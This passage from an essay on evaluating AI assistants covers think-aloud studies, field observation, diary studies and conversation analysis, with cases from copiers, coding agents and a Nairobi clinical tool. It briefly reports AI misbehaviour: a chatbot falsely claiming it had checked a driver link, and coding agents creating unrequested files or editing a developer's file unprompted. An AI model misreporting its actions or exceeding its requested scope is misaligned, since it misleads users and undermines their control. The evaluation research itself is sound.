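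But the context was invented. It can help test whether a model adapts to a person with those characteristics, but it doesn't reveal who actually asked. Real context has helped less than one might hope. The judges in Balepur and colleagues' study had the users' own papers and still couldn't predict their satisfaction. In Thomas and colleagues' tests on the public collection, adding the topic writer's account of what counted as relevant raised the judge's kappa by 0.06 on average, while asking the judge to start by scoring separate aspects raised kappa by 0.21. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), explaining the request helped with safety judgments on one set of prompts but made no significant difference on another. Context also can't include what happens after the conversation unless somebody follows up with the user.

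Having users rate the answers themselves closes more of the gap, since they know their purpose and whether an answer suited them. A thumbs-up button records neither, which is why the MonitrLLM form includes questions about both. Chouldechova and Mease had no way to find the people behind the queries in Google's logs, but assistant developers can ask users in the chat itself. They would still hear mainly from people who choose to answer, and what people volunteer can differ from ordinary use. For example, the queries that Google's assessors volunteered had about half as many spelling errors as ordinary ones.

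Users' ratings are also noisy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people who repeated a choice between two answers picked the same side 68% of the time. Raters can't be expected to match users' preferences much more closely than users match their own, so some of the disagreement in Chu and colleagues' study is probably noise. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that people's opinions of a model varied with whether it had met their expectations, but were not significantly related to its measured performance. Users can also be wrong about whether an answer helped them.

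Users often complain, rephrase or say thanks in later messages, which are already in the transcript. In the MonitrLLM data, conversations with a follow-up message failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% for those without one. A follow-up is therefore a real but weak sign of failure. A developer who treated every follow-up as a sign of failure would be wrong 70% of the time, and would still miss about nine of the 45 failures because those conversations had no second message.

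Chu and colleagues' data give a rough estimate of how much such clues add. The researchers tried to predict which of two dialogues by the same user was satisfying and which was not. A simple model using annotators' ratings of the individual turns was right 65% of the time. A model that also used when users continued or ended the conversation was right 70% of the time. The simple model was right 86% of the time when it used the users' own ratings of each turn. Adding the users' behaviour therefore closed about a quarter of the gap in accuracy between annotators' ratings and users' ratings.

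Higher figures for this approach may not measure the same thing. In *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025), a model estimated users' satisfaction, and people who reviewed the conversations agreed with it in over 87% of cases. The reviewers took corrections as a sign of dissatisfaction and thanks as a sign of satisfaction, but nobody asked the users. The woman with the passport form would probably have typed "thanks", and the reviewers would have taken that as a sign that she was satisfied.

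## Thinking aloud: what people say while they work

The woman with the passport form may well have thought about her flight while reading the answer. If she had been thinking aloud, an observer might have heard "I'll post it tonight, that leaves a week before I fly" and realised she was about to miss her flight. Few people talk like this naturally, so what they say in a think-aloud session is a good guide to ordinary use only if talking doesn't change what they do.

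### Three levels of speech

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, proposed the theory that researchers still use to judge this. They assume that people can report only what they are attending to, which sits in a short-term memory with room for about four familiar items. Speaking disturbs thinking only if it takes extra work to find the words, or to find something to say. This gives three levels:

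| Level | What the person puts into words | Example with an assistant | Predicted effect on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Words already in mind | Reading out "bring two photographs" | None |
| 2 | Something in mind but not yet in words, such as an image | "The button has gone grey" | Slower, otherwise unchanged |
| 3 | Something the person was not attending to, such as a reason | "I picked the first one because it looked official" | May change what the person does |

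Ericsson and Simon review an experiment by Karpf that fits the second prediction. Forty people thought aloud while working out which feature distinguished pairs of letters, and 20 others worked normally. Both groups solved about as many problems, but those who thought aloud took about 50% longer.

For Level 3, they cite experiments with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move disks between pegs. Gagné and Smith had some participants give a reason for every move. These participants needed fewer moves and later did better on a harder version. In a follow-up by other researchers, people who thought of a reason without saying it also needed fewer moves. So looking for reasons, rather than speaking, apparently improved their performance.

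In 2011, Fox, Ericsson and Best pooled the evidence on reactivity, meaning changes in behaviour caused by having to speak. Hertzum and Holmegaard (2013) summarise their results in *Thinking Aloud in the Presence of Interruptions and Time Constraints*. In 47 studies of speech at Levels 1 and 2, with 1,995 participants, speaking made tasks take longer but did not otherwise affect performance. In 27 studies where people also explained themselves, whether they spoke accounted for an average of 24% of the variation in performance. Giving reasons helped people with the disks but made their decisions worse in a simulated forest fire.

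Ericsson helped write both the theory and the review, so tests by other researchers are useful. *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 640 people who thought aloud during an arithmetic game with 60 who were not asked to speak. The think-aloud group solved 49% of the problems and the other group 53%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.067). The think-aloud group also took slightly longer, 125 seconds per problem instead of 118. The same problems were hard for both groups. Thinking aloud may therefore slightly reduce accuracy, but it doesn't seem to change where people get stuck.

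Hertzum and Holmegaard found a clearer exception. Their 32 participants tried to break codes while a second task interrupted them every 15 to 25 seconds. People who were thinking aloud took slightly longer to deal with each interruption than those who weren't (3.71 seconds against 3.38). When the interruptions were purely visual, they also solved more of the codes (63% against 39%). Nobody has a good explanation for the second result, but it suggests that thinking aloud may distort tests of AI systems that interrupt people with questions.

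The theory also implies that some things will never come up in a session. Practised steps become automatic and no longer pass through short-term memory, so someone who skims assistants' answers all day cannot report how they do it. Ericsson and Simon later excluded feelings from the thoughts they were trying to capture, although developers want to know when users are frustrated.

### How a session runs

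The researcher first chooses a task. In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026), a study of chatbot answers, each participant named a topic in advance and had 15 minutes to complete tasks about it with a chatbot. The researchers asked participants to say everything that went through their minds, including any confusion or frustration, and assured them they were not being tested.

Participants then practise thinking aloud. Hertzum and Holmegaard had theirs multiply 11 by 12, count the windows in a friend's home, name 20 animals and take a pen apart. Counting the windows is good practice for Level 2, because most people do it by picturing the home.

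Once the task starts, the researcher says as little as possible. When a participant was silent for more than 30 seconds, Hertzum and Holmegaard's experimenter said "keep talking", which doesn't suggest a topic. Asking "Why did you click that?" would prompt Level 3 speech. Ericsson and Simon warn even more strongly against questions like "Did you use X as a subgoal?", because people can answer yes without remembering doing so. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), a study of the chat assistant built into a web browser, the interviewer prompted people only when they fell silent and saved the "why" questions until after each task.

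The researcher records the participant's voice and screen and saves the chat, since a remark like "that's odd" means little unless you can see what the person was looking at. A coder then transcribes the speech, matches it to the screen and labels each relevant passage. The labels can come from a list made in advance or from the recordings themselves. *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026) used the second approach, called inductive coding. To find where the assistant failed to help, the coder also has to work out what the participant needed at each point and whether they got it.

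Coding recordings by hand takes a long time. Wurgaft and colleagues' two human coders took an average of 8 hours and 15 minutes to code 50 short recordings. At that rate, all 4,947 would have taken about 816 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, coded the full set in under two hours for $74. It agreed with the human coders somewhat less than they agreed with each other. Newer models would probably do better, but these recordings were unusually easy to code because they consisted of arithmetic steps.

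Many researchers ask for more than Levels 1 and 2. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people testing an AI fact-checker described their impressions and talked through their decisions. Hertzum (2024), in *Concurrent or Retrospective Thinking Aloud in Usability Tests*, calls this "relaxed" thinking aloud and calls the kind Ericsson and Simon recommend "classic". The classic kind is hard to enforce. In four sets of sessions that researchers described as classic, 14% to 50% of what people said was still explanations or descriptions of problems.

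### Talking during the task or afterwards

Researchers can ask people for their reasons without disturbing the task by waiting until it is over. In retrospective thinking aloud, people work in silence and then talk through what they did, usually while watching a recording of it. In concurrent thinking aloud, they talk as they work. Hertzum combined 29 studies containing 42 comparisons of the two methods.

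People succeeded at their tasks about equally often whether they talked while working or afterward. Tasks took 0.43 standard deviations longer when people talked while working, but retrospective sessions probably take longer overall because people go through everything twice. In a test of a healthcare system, retrospective sessions averaged 87 minutes and concurrent ones averaged 50.

Researchers found about the same number of problems per user with both variants. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.52 standard deviations fewer with the retrospective variant to 0.37 more, so there could still be a moderate difference. Hertzum also concludes, from four studies with 90 users, that people probably give more explanations and suggestions afterwards, though the interval for this result includes no difference. Any extra explanations did not lead researchers to find more problems.

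People may also misremember what they did. In one study that Hertzum reviews, researchers compared people's later accounts with recordings of their eye movements. In 88% of cases, the parts of the screen that people mentioned matched the parts they had looked at. In 9% they inserted something between the things they had looked at, and in 3% they mentioned something that was not in the eye-movement record. These results give some reason to trust statements like "then I went to the menu", but much less reason to trust explanations like "because I didn't trust the price", since an eye-tracker records where people look and not why.

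In studies of chatbots, the chat history is a convenient substitute for video as a reminder. When Ji and Rau used it in another of the studies, the retrospective sessions took no longer than the concurrent ones (about 19 minutes each). But a chat history doesn't show the sentence a user deleted or the paragraph she skipped, so it is a poor reminder of those moments. Video has a drawback too, because some people hate watching themselves make mistakes. In a study of frail older users, the researchers stopped three of five retrospective sessions for this reason.

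### What speaking adds and costs

The most direct comparison with silent sessions comes from MeasuringU, a firm that researches usability. In ten online studies with 423 participants, it randomly assigned people to think aloud or not while they attempted one task on a travel, property or restaurant website. No observer was present. Sauro and Lewis summarise these and the firm's related studies in *10 Key Takeaways from the Latest Research on Thinking Aloud*.

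Reviewers of 153 of the firm's videos found 36% to 50% more problems in those where participants thought aloud. These are the firm's own data, and its heading for the same finding gives "around 30%". A longer list of problems is not necessarily more accurate because, as Sauro and Lewis acknowledge, something a participant says can occasionally mislead the reviewer.

Hertzum's review helps show where the extra problems come from. In five website studies, researchers recorded whether they found each problem by watching, listening or both. Based on the averages they reported, they found 4% to 28% of problems by listening alone in concurrent sessions and 15% to 41% in retrospective ones. Listening probably matters more with an assistant, because users spend more of their time reading, while lost website users often click on the wrong thing, which an observer can see.

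Thinking aloud also has drawbacks. In MeasuringU's ten studies, tasks took about 16% longer when people thought aloud, or 20% longer counting only successful attempts, and people's ratings of how easy the tasks were fell by about 5%. Times and ratings from think-aloud sessions therefore aren't comparable with those from silent ones. Asking people to think aloud also makes them more likely to drop out, which affects who ends up in the sample.

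Even people who take part don't talk constantly. In 27 videos that the firm coded in detail, they spoke for only about a third of the task time. Half of what they said described what they were doing, and 27% explained their decisions. Wurgaft and colleagues had software remind people to speak every 20 seconds if they were too quiet, but still discarded 1,240 of 6,400 recordings because they contained nothing relevant.

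### An invented session

Suppose a woman uses an assistant to understand a hospital letter about her mother's operation. She pastes in the letter, and the assistant replies with a long summary that covers parking, medication and fasting. When she asks for a shorter version, the assistant correctly tells her that her mother must not eat after midnight and may have clear fluids until six. This example shows what each kind of record would contain.

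| Moment | What she typed | What she said | What she rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting | "What does my mum need to do before this?" | "I just want to know about breakfast. She's awful without her tea." | Nothing yet |
| After the long summary | "Shorter please, just food and drink" | "Why is it telling me about parking?" | 2 out of 5 |
| After the short answer | "Perfect, thank you" | "Clear fluids till six. Oh good, so she can have her tea, it's only a drop of milk." | 5 out of 5 |

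All three columns show that the first answer was too long, but only the second shows that the woman has misunderstood the next answer. Tea with milk is not a clear fluid, so the hospital may postpone the operation. As with the passport answer, a rater could have seen the risk of a misunderstanding, but not that this user had misunderstood. The rating is misleading here because it went up just as the failure happened.

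A more talkative researcher might also have missed the failure. If the researcher had asked the woman what "clear fluids" meant to her, she might have stopped, looked it up and got it right. With a neutral prompt or none, she says what she would have thought anyway. The researcher should tell her about the milk before she leaves. This assumes the researcher knows that milk doesn't count as a clear fluid.

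*ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected a written form of thinking aloud from 1,058 people. Participants chatted with one of 20 models about tasks of their own choosing and attached private notes explaining why they had sent a message or how they felt about a reply. They expressed dissatisfaction 1,000 times in the notes and 450 times in the messages from the same conversations.

Jin and colleagues also had three leading models of early 2026 guess what the notes said. An automated judge scored each guess from 1 (nothing in common with the real note) to 5. When guessing people's reactions to a reply, the models could usually also see the user's next message, and they averaged 2.54. They did slightly better at guessing why people had sent a message, averaging 2.93.

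The 1,000 may overestimate what people feel when nobody asks. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that people may form sharper opinions when they know they will have to write a note. Asking people for reasons also means asking for Level 3 speech. And notes would miss some failures that speech reveals. About 72% of the reactions were plainly approving, and the woman with the hospital letter would probably have written one of those. Her mistake came out because she was talking about tea rather than evaluating the answer.

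### Watching people use agents

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, for example by operating a web browser. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, had 31 people think aloud while using OpenAI's Operator, a competing agent called Manus, or both. Most participants often used chatbots, but none had used an agent before. Each attempted two of three tasks over a video call, with 20 minutes per task. The tasks were to plan a three-day holiday, make slides for a ten-minute talk, and decide how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development.

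Most people managed the tasks, which Shome and colleagues had chosen to be simple. On a standard usability questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, the average for each combination of agent and task was between 70 and 91. The sessions nevertheless revealed five barriers:

1. People did not know what the agent could do or what it expected of them. When Operator asked a user to take over the browser and log in to Google Slides, some thought it wanted them to make the slides. One complained, "I'm giving you a job, and you're throwing the job back at me".
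2. The agents assumed that people would trust them. Some users did not want to hand over their passwords, and one noticed that the agent had never asked how many beds she or he wanted.
3. The agents did not adapt to how people like to work. Some users wanted to shape every slide and others only wanted the result. One who asked for slides about bats got little more than photographs, which would suit an expert but not a beginner.
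4. Communicating with the agents took a lot of effort. Important steps disappeared in long logs, and people struggled to put into words everything that mattered to them about a flight.
5. The agents did not recognise their own limits. Operator kept trying to use slide-making websites that it could not control, and Manus invented courses.

A rater looking at the finished slides could have spotted invented facts, but could not have known that the person who had to present the bat photographs knew little about bats. The questionnaire would have missed much of this too. Shome and colleagues think the high scores and the barriers are both genuine, and that the scores may partly reflect the agents' novelty.

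Some failures did not appear in what people said either. Fourteen of the 31 ran into an operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a bot. Operator generally froze without an error message, and many of its users did not realise anything had gone wrong, but the researchers could tell from watching the screen.

The interviewer regularly asked people what they thought was happening and what they expected next. These are Level 3 questions, so they may have made people watch the agent more closely than they would have at home. The study is good evidence that the barriers exist, but weaker evidence of how much they trouble people working alone. Both products have changed since the study, and OpenAI has merged Operator into ChatGPT.

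In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), students used OpenClaw, a newer agent, for five tasks that involved files and email. After each task, they rated the agent on seven scales and wrote down what had been most confusing or risky. Collecting opinions afterwards doesn't interfere with the task, but students may leave out confusion they had resolved or forgotten by then.

### Prompts, waits and silence

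Unlike with websites, people already put their thoughts into words when they use assistants. On Ericsson and Simon's theory, someone writing a prompt has the words in mind, so saying them aloud should be Level 1 speech and not change how they work. This prediction still needs testing on assistants, because the comparisons of speaking and silent participants described above used puzzles, simulations and websites.

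Explaining a request to a researcher could make a person notice what is missing from it. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026), 16 people used a side chat that listed the decisions an agent was making, and the list helped them notice things they had forgotten to specify. If thinking aloud has the same effect, people will write better prompts in the session than at home, and the researcher will see fewer failures caused by vague requests than occur at home.

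Some users also think aloud in their messages to the assistant. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) identified 193 such messages in chats about a task that involved choosing squares. Some users named the square they were considering and asked whether it was a good choice, and messages like these were more likely to get the correct answer in reply. Typed thoughts therefore cannot simply replace spoken ones, because an assistant responds to what the user writes, whereas a well-trained researcher says "keep talking".

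Agents create the opposite difficulty, because they can work for minutes at a time while the user has little to do. Prompting someone to speak every 20 or 30 seconds would make them invent a commentary, which is Level 3 speech again. It would also keep them at the screen when they might otherwise do something else. Pu and colleagues interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who used agents daily. Ten said they often watched the agent work, but they mostly could not follow its record of its own reasoning. Eleven switched to other work during waits, and seven mentioned using their phones or social media. One regularly missed when the agent finished, even while watching for it.

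A researcher can avoid the wait by replaying an earlier run. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) recorded agents doing a set of tasks, then replayed the recordings during the sessions as if the agent were working live. This saves time and gives every participant the same run, but researchers can't see the agent misunderstand a request that the participant wrote. Researchers can also let people stay silent while the agent works and ask them to think aloud only when they write the request, answer the agent's questions and read the result. They can go through the rest with participants afterwards, using the recording.

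None of these arrangements shows what people do when they are free to walk away. A participant stays at the screen because a researcher is there. At home, the same person might make lunch and come back to find that the agent had stopped after two minutes to ask for a password.

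## Watching people in their own setting

Researchers have to go where the work happens to find out what people do when nobody is keeping them at the screen. The best-known study of this kind began after users told Xerox that one of its large copiers was "too complicated", which puzzled the designers. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, the thesis behind an influential 1987 book, Suchman (1985) describes how she first spent about 20 hours in offices watching new users. They were visibly lost, but she was lost too and could not work out from her notes why they were struggling. So she filmed people using the copier with a new built-in help system, on tasks that had caused trouble in the offices.

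### What the photocopier could detect

The help system asked users what they wanted to copy, matched their answers to a plan and displayed the instructions step by step. It advanced when it detected certain actions, such as pressing a button or closing a cover. Some participants worked in pairs and told each other what they thought was going on, which gave Suchman a natural version of thinking aloud.

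She transcribed the recordings into four columns. Here is a simplified version of a misunderstanding that several people had while copying a book:

| What the machine could not detect | What it could detect | What the display showed | The designers' reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users read "slide the document cover" and think it means the whole book-copying attachment | The attachment closes | The earlier instruction to open the attachment | Nobody can copy a book with the attachment closed |
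| Users think this is the next step and open it again | The attachment opens | The instruction to place the book and slide the document cover | The user is ready to place the book |

Some users went round this loop more than once. One pair escaped when they finally noticed the real document cover.

Suchman describes two ways such trouble can stay hidden. In a false alarm, the user thinks something has gone wrong when it hasn't. Two people who wanted five copies of a bound document got only one, because the copier first makes a loose master copy and then copies that. They stopped, unsure what to do, and the machine couldn't detect their doubt. On a garden path, the user makes a mistake, but the machine's response makes it seem correct. One pair loaded a single page instead of the whole document. The display told them to remove the original, so they took the page out and put in the next one,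 thinking they were following the instructions.

Suchman argues that this happened because the designers misunderstood what plans do. They assumed that a plan produces a person's actions, so a machine programmed with the plan would need only a few signals to track what the person is doing. Suchman argues that people instead use plans as a resource, and that even a good instruction leaves them to work out what it means in their situation, such as which part is the "document cover". Two people talking constantly detect and repair such misunderstandings because they share a situation, but the copier had access to its users only through what she calls a "key-hole".

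The key-hole is much wider for today's assistants, because people now type many of the questions that Suchman's participants asked each other. Someone who sends a photograph of the copier and asks which part is the document cover will probably get the right answer, and an agent that can see the screen has access to still more. Before ChatGPT, Suchman (2021) maintained in *Talk with Machines, Redux* that her argument still held and that there had been little progress towards machines capable of social interaction. If the claim is that machines can't help repair a misunderstanding, it no longer holds, since assistants now do this routinely, though not reliably.

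Still, an assistant can respond only to the information it receives. With access to her calendar, an assistant could have found the flight that the woman with the passport form forgot to mention. But it couldn't have learned from any file that the other woman thought tea with milk was a clear fluid. People leave out such details because they don't know the details matter. A rater who reads the transcript sees only what the assistant saw, or less if the assistant could also see files or the screen.

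### Notes, visits, diaries and recordings

In participant observation, the researcher spends days or months among the people being studied, often helping with the work, and writes field notes during the day or soon after. Good notes separate what happened ("she closed the chat and phoned a colleague") from the researcher's interpretation ("she didn't trust the answer"). Participant observation is the best method for seeing when people don't use an assistant, because someone who never opens it leaves no transcript. It also reveals workarounds and the influence of colleagues, such as a manager who wants every AI-written letter redone. But notes are selective, and as Suchman found, an observer who doesn't understand the trouble can't write down what caused it.

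Contextual inquiry is quicker. Karen Holtzblatt and Hugh Beyer, who popularised it in the 1990s, compare the observer to an apprentice. The observer sits beside one person for an hour or two while they do their own work, asks about it as it happens, and offers interpretations for the person to correct. If an office worker pastes an assistant's summary into an email and then deletes half of it, the observer might say, "So you're cutting it because your boss won't read that much?" and learn that the deleted half was confidential. In a laboratory the email would have had no real recipient, so the worker would have had no reason to delete anything. But such questions prompt the Level 3 speech that Ericsson and Simon warned about, and may change what the person does next.

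Diary studies cover the hours when no observer is present. Participants make a short entry each time they use the assistant, or each evening, usually for one to several weeks. The MonitrLLM study was close to a diary study, since students described their own conversations over two weeks. Researchers can also ask participants about times they considered using the assistant but didn't, and can follow up on an answer it gave earlier: "On Monday you asked about your lease. What happened?" A developer would learn about the missed flight from this kind of follow-up. But people forget entries, skip them on busy days and can't report a mistake they never noticed.

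Without a diary, researchers often have to rely on participants' memory. In *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a case study of eleven teams in a software organisation, the researchers asked people about a specific recent task, which is easier to recall accurately than general habits. The researchers are careful not to claim they observed anyone's behaviour.

Screen recording captures what people do between messages, such as the prompt they typed and deleted, the search they ran to check an answer, and which sentences they kept. Much of this happens outside the chat. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), a study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, reviews earlier research in which workers compared answers across several tools and sources before relying on them. An assistant's own log would contain only the part of that work done in that assistant. A screen recording shows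 more, but it still misses the phone, the printout and the colleague at the next desk.

All these methods depend on someone's interpretation. Suchman illustrates this with the philosopher John Searle's story of a detective who follows a man round a supermarket and lists what he buys. If "bacon" is on both the detective's list and the man's own shopping list, but the man comes home with pork chops, the lists agree and both are wrong about what happened. Suchman concludes that researchers need to compare their interpretation with the participant's and have a record that depends on neither. Video lets colleagues replay the event and disagree about it, but it still involves interpretation because someone chose where to point the camera and which minutes to analyse. A participant may also accept a wrong interpretation out of politeness.

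### How people repair misunderstandings

Conversation analysis is a way of studying recordings or transcripts turn by turn. Okada (2024), in *A Conversation Analysis of Interactions between Users and a Language Model*, explains its main rule of evidence, the next-turn proof procedure. Analysts use the listener's next turn to see how they understood the speaker, instead of guessing what the speaker meant. In one example that Suchman quotes, a doctor asks a patient about palpitations. The patient says no, and adds that their feet don't hurt but sometimes swell. The doctor realizes that the patient doesn't know the word and explains it. If the patient had only said "no", the misunderstanding would have gone unnoticed.

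Okada used the method on chats between non-experts and a language model. Her participants rephrased questions, gave the system feedback and quizzed it, and often seemed to assume that it shared knowledge it didn't have. A rephrased question is therefore a clue to how the user understood the previous answer, and the analyst can compare it with the original question to see what was missing.

Erdal (2025), in *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, searched a public collection of about a million chatbot conversations for ones in which users recognised an error and pursued it over several turns. He analysed 24 and describes four things that users did:

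- They told the chatbot what they knew to be true.
- They asked a question whose answer they already knew, to test it.
- They asked whether it had made something up or deceived them.
- They complained.

An automated judge could easily mistake the second for an ordinary request for information. The complaints also show how a chatbot can seem to fix a mistake when it has only apologised. After the chatbot gave several wrong links for a laptop driver, one user wrote, "I have to find it myself". The chatbot apologised and suggested that the link might have changed since it last checked, although it had never checked.

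This gives developers more detail than counting follow-up messages, which were only a weak sign of failure in the MonitrLLM data. But Erdal chose conversations in which the user had noticed an error and kept typing, so a user who believed the error or gave up after the first wrong link would not be among the 24. The woman with the hospital letter typed "Perfect, thank you", and an analyst applying the next-turn rule would have to conclude that she had understood. The log also doesn't show whether the laptop's owner ever found the driver. Someone would have to record the rest of the screen or ask the owner to find out.

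### Developers working with coding agents

Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 experienced developers use coding agents between August and October 2025. Each developer worked for 45 minutes on a task they had chosen, using their normal tools and thinking aloud over Zoom, then answered questions for another 30 minutes. Eight brought tasks from their jobs, and five brought open-source or personal projects. The researchers also surveyed 99 developers found through AI-related projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

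The title refers to "vibe coding", which originally meant letting an agent write a program without reviewing the code. None of the 13 participants worked that way. Nine worked on tasks within their expertise and reviewed every change the agent made. Three worked on unfamiliar tasks and did not necessarily read the code, but they monitored the agent's decisions and the program's behavior. The last wrote the code himself and had the agent explain the existing program.

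The recordings also contained details that people would be unlikely to report in a survey. Two developers had plans of about 70 steps but never gave the agent more than six at a time. The typical developer averaged 1.8 steps per prompt. Those figures are probably out of date, since the agents ran on models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. But people worked in small steps because they wanted to follow what was happening, and that reason may still apply. Eight of the 13 said that agents sometimes did more than asked, such as creating extra files or installing unnecessary packages. One developer said "Well, that's not nice" when the agent changed a file he was editing without being told to.

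A rater looking at the finished code might like the extra work, but it gives the developer more code to review. Even an edit that a rater would call correct can interrupt what the developer was doing.

One objection to this method is that people behave differently when someone is watching, which researchers often call the Hawthorne effect after a series of factory studies in the United States. This matters here because professionals would want a researcher to see them supervising the assistant carefully. Huang and colleagues also asked questions throughout, which may have prompted more checking.

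Other evidence partly answers the objection. In the survey, where nobody was watching, half of the respondents said they directed the design themselves, though people may also want to look careful in a survey. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software workers give agents permission to act, summarises research in which even self-described vibe coding involved inspecting, testing and editing code. But it also cites a finding that proposed code changes written with AI went through faster, and with fewer recorded comments and reviews, than those written by people alone. Developers may check less in everyday work than on Zoom, or they may have checked the code before submitting it. I am inclined to believe that professionals supervise agents, but not that they always do it this thoroughly.

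Researchers can reduce the effect of being watched by staying longer, so people get used to them, and by promising to report nothing to the employer. They can also compare what they saw with logs from days when nobody visited. But a 45-minute session gives people little time to relax, and people who have agreed to share their logs know that someone may read them.

Confidentiality also limits what observers can see. Huang and colleagues had trouble finding developers who could show their work to outsiders, so the most secret projects are probably missing from the sample. Researchers can sign confidentiality agreements, blur recordings or let participants pause the recording. But people are most likely to pause when something embarrassing or sensitive comes up, which may be when the assistant's help matters most.

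### Clinicians and an AI tool in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi. It worked with OpenAI to study AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes for mistakes (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*).

In the first version, clinicians had to press a button to get advice. Penda's staff rated 100 randomly chosen cases, gave 85 of the answers a 4 or 5 out of 5, and found none unsafe. Yet clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored advice that was correct and practical, so a developer who had only the ratings would have wrongly thought the tool was nearly finished.

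The second version runs in the background during every visit. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell offers optional advice, and a red pop-up requires the clinician to acknowledge it before continuing. Penda kept changing the tool and the way clinicians worked with it:

| Problem | How Penda found it | What Penda changed |
|---|---|---|
| Advice arrived after the clinician had explained the next steps to the patient | Testing before launch | The tool now runs as soon as the clinician leaves a section of the notes |
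| Clinicians waited in case an alert was coming | Early versions of the screen | Added the green tick |
| Alerts asked for tests that the clinics did not offer | Surveys and group discussions | Rewrote the model's instructions |
| Answers came too slowly in real visits | Shadowing clinicians at every clinic | Rebuilt the software to answer in under three seconds on average |
| Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicine | Working with clinicians during the rollout | Coached them to write notes during the visit |

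Server logs could also have shown the slow answers, which appeared only when many clinicians used the tool at once. Penda learned by shadowing clinicians that the delay was stopping them from using the advice. Rating the advice would not detect the problem of late notes, because even good advice is useless after the patient has left.

Logs were better for measuring how often clinicians left a problem unresolved. Penda had randomly given half of its clinicians access to the tool. For the rest, the tool ran silently and recorded the alerts they would have seen. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert. That rate alone didn't show whether clinicians hadn't seen the alert or had read it and disagreed. Penda then coached clinicians and told each one how their rate compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% among those with the tool and stayed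 at about 40% among the others.

Here the effect of being watched was part of the intervention. During the coaching period, independent physicians who rated the notes found 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool than among those without it. In the first month, the difference was 4% and statistically uncertain. Penda had also made the tool faster, so the improvement can't all be credited to coaching. A clinic that installed the same software without watching and coaching its clinicians might see less benefit. The physicians also saw only the notes, and clinicians could clear some alerts by writing fuller notes without changing the patient's treatment.

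The effect on patients is less clear. When Penda phoned them eight days later, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about 39% of patients answered.

A later randomised trial in Penda's clinics was designed to measure outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* that the tool again improved the notes. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, they estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%, but the confidence interval ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher, so it remains unclear whether patients benefited. One of the trial's researchers told NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second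 sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

Agweyu and colleagues also had experts review 1,000 red alerts. The experts considered 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed 20% fully and 57% partly, and the experts judged 72% of the clinicians' decisions about the advice unjustified. Some of those decisions were probably mistakes, but a reviewer may not know that a patient had already left, or could not afford a test, unless the clinician wrote it down.

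Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer who used the tool, told NPR that its advice was helpful about half the time and seldom wrong. Her estimate is one person's impression and covers more than red alerts, but it fits the distinction between correct advice and helpful advice. She also described a baby with a fever and a stuffy nose whom she would have diagnosed with a cold and sent home. She got a yellow alert to check his heart, which was useful only because she acted on it. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

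Observing such visits raises harder privacy questions than watching someone write code, because a patient is present. Korom and colleagues used records only from patients who had consented to research, about 78% of eligible visits. Penda removed details that could identify patients or clinicians before the researchers saw the notes. These precautions are sensible, but they mean researchers can't go back and ask someone why they ignored an alert.

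## Failures that neither the user nor the rater reports

Penda's staff rated the tool's advice highly while clinicians were often ignoring it. A developer who waits for low ratings or complaints will miss failures like that. There are at least six ways a conversation can fail without producing either:

- The user leaves out a fact that would have changed the answer, as the woman with the passport form did.
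- The assistant gives a plausible answer to a slightly different question, and the user doesn't notice.
- The user believes something false that the assistant wrote.
- The assistant gives the right answer, but the user misunderstands it or doesn't act on it, as with the hospital letter.
- The user gives up and leaves without saying so.
- The user feels that the assistant saved time when it actually cost time.

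One conversation can fail in several of these ways. Someone who leaves out a symptom may get a plausible answer about the wrong illness and believe it.

### Where medical advice gets lost

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much of an assistant's medical knowledge reaches the person using it. Between August and October 2024, they recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each up to two of ten written scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

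The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the last group used a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups supplied 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best course of action |
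|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People without an assigned model had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people who had one, and did about as well at choosing what to do.

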